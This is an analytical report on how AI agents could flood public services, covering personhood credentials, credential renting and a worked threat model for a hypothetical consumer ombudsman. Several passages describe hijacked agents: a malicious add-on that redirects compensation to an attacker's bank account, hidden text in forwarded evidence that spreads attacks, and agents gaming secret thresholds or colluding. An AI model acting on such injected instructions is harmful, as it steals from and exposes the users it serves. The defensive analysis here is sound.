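An AI platform already knows which account each agent works for, so it could start giving out tokens quickly. It also has reason to be careful, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that gave out too many. But an account that requires only a phone number can cost a few cents, and people who run an agent on their own computer have no platform to vouch for them.

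Governments are better placed to count people. EU countries must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, and each country's identity data must be unique to one person. Porcelli proposes that people show this data to a single issuer, which gives them a fixed number of blindly signed tokens for each period. Websites would see only the tokens. If a site accepts several issuers, the number of separate visitors that one person can pretend to be, N, is at most

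N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

where each k is the number of tokens that one issuer gives a person per period. If the pizzeria accepts three issuers that each give out ten tokens, one person can appear there as up to 30 visitors.

This limit does not yet cap what each person can get. To avoid keeping names, the issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates. But the current wallet design lets users delete a pseudonym and create another, so a person could come back for ten more tokens.

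World scans people's irises instead of relying on identity documents. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World launched tools for banks in October that combine checks for a live person with credentials and verification of AI agents. Some governments have restricted World's data collection for allegedly breaking local laws, though they later lifted some of the restrictions.

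### The case for personhood credentials

The best-known general proposal, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), leaves the choice of issuer open. It defines a personhood credential by two requirements. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can connect the pseudonyms even if the services and issuers share their records.

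The pizzeria would know a returning customer by a pseudonym such as "visitor 4172". If that customer kept placing fake orders, the pizzeria could ban the pseudonym, and the customer couldn't get a new one there by opening another account. A cinema would know the same person by an unrelated pseudonym. People could also use their credentials to show that their agent acts for a real person, and a service could suspend someone who failed to deal with harm their agent caused.

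The proposal assumes that AI cannot enroll in person or break the cryptography. The cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve, so issuers would need a way to replace every credential quickly if somebody solved one.

With personhood credentials, a person could still have an agent run a scam through one verified dating profile, but not through 300 at once. Adler and colleagues expect this limit to reduce the damage greatly, though they do not claim that it would end deception.

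### People who rent out their credentials

The strongest evidence against that expectation comes from Idena, a blockchain that tried to give each person one account. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studies it from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles. The puzzles kept bots out during that period, and hardly anyone could solve enough to keep more than two or three accounts.

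Idena also tried to prevent people from selling accounts. It locked 20% of what each account earned, and a seller could cancel the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. This discouraged outright sales, so organizers rented people instead. These "puppeteers" had participants take the test and hand over their secret keys, and at best paid them. By May 2022, 23 groups or individuals controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%, even though every account had a real person behind it.

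Idena paid its users $2 to $14 per session, which puppeteers could collect. A credential that pays nothing would attract fewer puppeteers, but an attacker could still offer people money to lend theirs. At Idena's rates, the landlord's rival would pay $600 to $4,200 to rent 300 people's credentials, compared with $24 to $306 for 300 accounts that need only a phone number. A plan worth $1,000 to the rival might still be profitable at the higher price. People might also accept less than Idena's rates, because lending a credential for a single complaint takes less effort than an Idena session.

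Agents make renting harder to detect. Letting one's own agent use a credential is technically the same as renting it to a stranger, so Porcelli's design can't distinguish the two. Researchers have proposed making sales risky with credentials that would let a buyer steal the seller's secret, but nobody has yet adapted them to Privacy Pass.

### Who is left out, and who decides

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. Credentials based on such documents would exclude them and many refugees, and Porcelli's version would also exclude anyone without an EU wallet. Credentials based on devices would exclude people with old phones or unusual software.

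PACT lets people without an endorsement use the methods sites use today, such as solving a puzzle or opening an account. This keeps honest people from losing access, but attackers can use the same methods. A site can keep most attackers out by requiring an in-person visit, but this would exclude some disabled people who could not make the trip.

A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for its own use. In Porcelli's design, a government that revoked someone's identity data would stop them from getting new tokens, but the tokens they already had would work until the end of the period. The government could not see which sites they visited, but if it also ran the issuer, it would know who had tokens and how often they collected them.

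Having several issuers would limit this power, since a person rejected by one could try another. In a small user study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some participants preferred this arrangement, while others wanted a single issuer they could trust, such as the government. But accepting several issuers would also let each person hold more credentials. If the housing office accepted five issuers that each gave people one credential, one tenant could file five complaints. The office could tolerate that, since five is far fewer than 300, but the extra credentials would matter more in a vote that a few hundred people could decide.

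Cloudflare describes the wider problem as a tradeoff in which a system can have any two of decentralization, anonymity and accountability, but no widely deployed system yet has all three. It also warns that sites could ask people to prove more over time. A token that once showed that someone had solved a puzzle might later show that they have an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare would still build the technology because sites are already demanding accounts and blocking shared addresses, which reveals more about people and shuts many of them out. Cloudflare sells protection against bots and would benefit if sites adopted its credentials, but sites do use the alternatives it describes.

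### A real person can still mean harm

A credential can show that a person is behind an agent, but not what that person wants. The prankster who orders fake pizzas and the tenant who forges a lease are both real people, so both could hold credentials. Credentials would not reduce a surge of honest complaints either, because every tenant could have a credential.

An agent's owner may not know what it is doing. A hijacked agent can use its owner's credentials, and under the plan by Schlesinger and colleagues, the user bears the consequences of what the agent does. If one company manages limits for many sites, an attack on a pizzeria could also lock the owner out of a pharmacy. Because the credential is anonymous, the company would not know whom to warn.

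## A threat model worked through for one service

A limit of one complaint per person is useful only if many of a service's extra complaints come from people posing as others. An invented example, with assumed numbers, shows how a service could work this out. A consumer ombudsman is a free public body that settles disputes between customers and companies over things like broadband bills. Its staff can handle 10,000 complaints a year. Each year 400,000 people have a grievance, and today 2% of them complain, or 8,000 people. Once agents do most of the work of making a complaint, 6% complain, or 24,000 people.

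Real ombudsmen have seen smaller increases, at least within a single year. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received 14,259 new complaints in 2025/26, up 37%, and resolved 8,199, according to the Office for Legal Complaints' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, partly, it believes, because AI tools suggest it to people looking for help with EU institutions. Australia's financial complaints authority told Capital Brief that it received 23% more complaints in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If growth continued at these rates, 8,000 complaints would triple in roughly two and a half to five years. AI may explain only part of the growth. The Legal Ombudsman says that law firms handling complaints badly and people across society being more willing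 to complain also contribute.

### Rating the ombudsman's exposure

Schmitz and colleagues, who collected the 84 cases of possible flooding, also drew up a risk matrix with 13 factors. Five concern how likely a service is to be flooded, and eight concern how severe the effects would be. The table applies these factors to the ombudsman.

| Factors | The ombudsman's situation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
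| **Likelihood** | | |
| Agents' capability and people's access to them | Free chatbots can write a complete complaint | High |
| How easily agents can use the service | A web form with a free-text box and no login | High |
| Effort to submit | An evening spent finding bills and emails | High |
| Expected benefit | A 30% chance of $300, or $90 | Medium |
| **Severity** | | |
| Processing capacity (four factors) | Staff read every complaint, and only 2,000 places are spare | High |
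| Legal duties and fixed rules (two factors) | Every complaint needs a reasoned decision, and the law forbids fees for consumers | High |
| Take-up assumed in the budget | 2% of people with a grievance | High |
| Cost of each successful complaint | The company pays the award | Low |

Effort is rated a high risk because it now deters some people from complaining, and agents can remove that barrier. Legal duties rule out some quick responses, such as charging a fee. The ombudsman is better off in one respect than a benefits office, which must also pay out on each successful claim.

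The ratings can't be added up to give a probability. Schmitz and colleagues built the matrix from theory, their cases and earlier surges in demand, and have not yet tested how well the factors predict flooding. The matrix covers only flooding, so the ombudsman has to consider forgery and hijacked agents separately.

### The five cases

| Case | Assumed volume or probability | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
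| Ordinary users acting separately | 21,000 complaints a year | The ombudsman sees them all, and each AI provider sees only its own users' |
| Ordinary users acting together | 3,000 complaints in one week | The ombudsman and the consumer group that organizes them |
| Malicious users acting separately | 240 forged claims a year | The company concerned, if it checks its records |
| One actor with many accounts | 10,000 invented complaints a year from 500 accounts | The ombudsman sees 20 complaints per account, and a provider may see shared payment cards |
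| Hijacked agents | A 10% chance each year that an attacker hijacks 400 complainants' agents | The provider, and the ombudsman if bank details change |

**Ordinary users acting separately.** With 24,000 honest complaints a year, the ombudsman's backlog grows by 14,000 each year. By the end of the first year, a new complaint waits about 17 months. The backlog starts growing long before complaints triple, once more than 2.5% of people with a grievance complain.

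Suppose staff settle half of complaints early by agreement, in two hours each, and fully investigate the rest, in eight hours each. The average is five hours, so 10,000 complaints take 50,000 hours. The four-to-one ratio is realistic, since the Office for Legal Complaints reports direct costs of £487 for an early resolution and £2,013 for an investigation. Each route accounted for about half of the complaints the Office resolved.

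At five hours each, 24,000 complaints would require 2.4 times as many staff. If a simpler procedure let staff settle 80% early, the average would fall to 3.2 hours and the present staff could handle 15,625. Grouping similar complaints would save further time. If 8,000 of the 24,000 concerned a few shared problems, such as one company's unfair exit fee, staff could investigate some test cases and then settle the others in about half an hour each. All the complaints would then take 55,200 hours and require about 10% more staff.

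Longer complaints could reduce these savings. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which handles disputes with UK financial companies, estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Some paid representatives sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. If 35% of complaints took 20% longer to handle, the ombudsman would need 18% more staff instead of 10%.

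**Ordinary users acting together.** The consumer group's 3,000 complaints are among the 8,000 about shared problems. Handling the group's complaints one at a time would take 15,000 hours, or 30% of the year's work. Test cases reduce that to 1,500 hours.

Companies that file complaints for a share of the award also coordinate large numbers of ordinary people. After the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging these companies, the share of their complaints that were withdrawn or abandoned fell from more than a third in 2024/25 to 19% in the last nine months of 2025, though other reforms may have contributed.

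**Malicious users acting separately.** The ombudsman can compare each claim with the company's records. Suppose this check flags 90% of forged claims but also 2% of honest ones. Staff would then have 216 forged claims and 480 honest ones flagged, so they should ask for another document before rejecting any of them. They also can't rely on the company's records alone, because the company has a reason to deny the sale. The check would miss the other 24 forged claims, which would cost companies $7,200 a year at $300 each.

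**One actor with many accounts.** A company might use 500 accounts to file 10,000 invented complaints and overwhelm a rival. A cap of one open complaint per account would limit it to 500 at a time, but it could buy another 9,500 phone-verified accounts for $760 to $9,690 at the prices given earlier. The ombudsman therefore needs a cap of one open complaint per verified person, enforced with a digital identity check or an anonymous credential. If none of the 500 accounts can pass, all 10,000 complaints are blocked. If the company rents 100 real people's identities, it can still have 100 complaints open at once.

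The check also affects honest people. If 3% of the 24,000 cannot complete it online, 720 people need another way to complain, such as by phone.

**Hijacked agents.** A malicious add-on could make agents change the bank account for a user's compensation. If 30% of the 400 users are due $300 each, the attacker could take $36,000. The ombudsman can phone complainants on the number they first gave before accepting new bank details. If this prevents 95% of the thefts, the attacker would still take six awards, worth $1,800 in total, in a year with an attack, or $180 a year on average.

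The phone call doesn't help users whose agents have already leaked their bills and emails. Providers and users are responsible for preventing those leaks. The ombudsman could also spread an attack by accident, because it forwards companies' evidence to complainants, whose agents then read it. Removing hidden text from this evidence would block one way for an attack to spread.

### What the cap achieves

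The table leaves out the 240 forged claims, which are too few to change the result.

| | Honest complaints | Complaints from fake accounts | Complaints beyond yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents, no new defense | 24,000 | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| One open complaint per verified person | 24,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Cap, plus 80% settled early | 24,000 | 0 | about 8,400 |
| Cap, early settlement and test cases | 24,000 | 0 | about 2,300 |

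The cap removes the 10,000 fake complaints but none of the 16,000 extra honest ones, because those come from different people who each file one complaint. Handling the honest complaints requires more staff or a simpler procedure. If nobody attacks the ombudsman with fake accounts, the cap removes nothing and still inconveniences 720 people.

Simplifying the procedure may be harder than the table suggests. The Legal Ombudsman has already piloted AI tools and streamlined its work, but it has concluded that further efficiency gains under its current model will not let it keep up with demand, reduce its backlog and shorten waits at the same time.

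### If complaints arrive together

Suppose the ombudsman expands until it can handle 500 complaints a week, or 26,000 a year. If 24,000 arrive evenly over a year, staff receive about 460 a week and can keep up. But many agents may complain at once, for example because they follow the same news.

Now suppose half the year's complaints arrive in four weeks and the rest arrive evenly over the other 48. At the end of the surge, 10,000 complaints are waiting. The last person in line waits 20 weeks, and the backlog takes 40 weeks to clear. The service can therefore have ample capacity for the year as a whole and still leave people waiting for months. The cap still doesn't help, but test cases become more valuable, because complaints that arrive together often have the same cause.

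Real demand can swing this sharply. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 14,400 complaints about motor finance commissions in the last quarter of 2024 and only 400 in the same quarter of 2025. By then, the regulator had paused the handling of these complaints and announced plans for a customer compensation scheme. A bill before the UK Parliament would help the regulator respond quickly to mass redress events, according to the Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet August 2026* (2026).

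### If more or fewer complaints have merit

The 30% chance of success is also realistic, since the Financial Ombudsman Service found for the consumer in 27% of cases in the last quarter of 2025, or 31% excluding motor finance. But the extra complaints that agents bring might be weaker or stronger than today's.

Suppose staff can screen a complaint accurately in one hour and then spend the usual five hours on each valid one. Suppose also that the ombudsman could legally charge a fee, and that the fee would cut the number of complaints to 10,000 by deterring valid and invalid ones equally.

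| Share of the 16,000 extra complaints with merit | Valid complaints in total | Hours needed with screening | Valid complaints the fee deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 44,000 | about 2,300 |
| 30% | 7,200 | 60,000 | 4,200 |
| 50% | 10,400 | 76,000 | about 6,100 |

At 10%, screening fits within the 50,000 hours available, so the ombudsman would not have to hire anyone. At 30%, it would need more staff or a faster way to settle valid complaints. At 50%, the valid complaints alone exceed its capacity, and companies could prevent many of them by refunding customers directly.

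Screening this accurately in an hour may be impossible. The Financial Ombudsman Service has consulted on a more modest step, a registration stage that would hold complaints until they are ready to investigate. That could save staff from chasing missing documents, but it could still let through complete complaints that have no merit.

### What other methods would have found

STRIDE, a security method developed at Microsoft, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst typically draws a diagram of a system and considers which of these threats could affect each part. For the ombudsman, spoofing covers the 500 fake accounts, and information disclosure covers leaked bills.

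An analyst could list the surge of honest complaints as denial of service, but the usual defenses, blocking or slowing traffic, would turn away people with valid ones. Forged receipts are also easy to overlook, because a real user uploads them through the proper form.

STRIDE would, however, catch problems that the five cases leave out, such as someone altering a decision in the ombudsman's database or a junior employee's account having access to every file. Repudiation becomes more important with agents. If an agent accepts a $50 settlement and its user later denies approving it, the ombudsman needs a record of who agreed to what.

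Several newer methods adapt STRIDE to agents. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents, which would make the hijacked agents harder to overlook. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) adds "emergent threats", such as collusion and unexpected group behavior, but offers no technical defense against them, leaving them to separate governance. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) includes failures that involve no attacker, such as one agent giving another instructions too vague to follow. The ombudsman's surge, by contrast, comes from agents that work properly.

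*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, comes closer. It distinguishes agents under one organization's control, agents whose organizations accept common rules, and agents in open environments where nobody sets rules for all of them. Complainants' agents mostly belong in the last group, unless the ombudsman makes them accept terms of use.

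The framework lists Sybil attacks and instructions that spread from agent to agent. It also covers agents that exhaust a shared resource while each pursues a reasonable goal, and agents that cause instability by reacting to the same signal. It therefore covers surges in demand from honest agents, including sudden ones.

But for an exhausted resource, the framework mainly selects quotas, prices, rationing and automatic pauses, which limit demand without helping staff handle more complaints. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping the thresholds for these pauses secret so that agents can't game them, but a public ombudsman would struggle to justify a secret limit on complaints. Because the framework focuses on how agents affect one another, it gives less attention to a person reading thousands of complaints that agents wrote. It also excludes failures caused by people who break agreed rules,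 so it would not cover the forged receipts.

### What the ombudsman should measure

| Assumption | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Complaints rise from 2% to 6% of people with a grievance | A yearly survey that asks companies' customers whether they had a grievance, complained or used an agent |
| A complaint takes five hours on average | Staff time on a random sample, with and without signs of AI writing |
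| 30% of complaints have merit | Outcomes for the same sample, including settlements and withdrawals |
| Complaints arrive evenly | Weekly counts for each company and type of problem |
| 500 accounts are fake | Phone calls to a random sample of complainants |
| 3% of people cannot pass the identity check | The number who start the check and give up, by age and disability |
| An attacker hijacks 400 agents in one year out of ten | Changes of bank details that complainants say they did not request |

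A sample of about 350 complaints is enough to estimate the share written with AI to within five percentage points, if that share is near 35% and staff can recognize such complaints. Weekly counts take less work, because the ombudsman already has the data. If people complained independently at an average of 460 a week, about 95% of weeks would bring between 417 and 503 complaints. Much larger swings would suggest that complaints are correlated or vary by season. The ombudsman could also collect data on who gives up. The Legal Ombudsman raised the share of people for whom it has equality data from 5% to 95% by improving the questions on its online form.

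The ombudsman should start with staff time and merit, because they determine whether it needs more staff, better screening or a simpler procedure. The rate of forgery is less urgent, because even ten times the assumed rate would mean 2,400 forged claims, compared with 16,000 extra honest complaints.

Schmitz and colleagues call for testing governments' responses for effectiveness and side effects. The ombudsman could do this by randomly assigning half of new complaints to the simpler procedure for three months. It could compare staff hours, awards and appeals between the two groups, and have experienced investigators recheck some decisions from each without knowing which procedure produced them.
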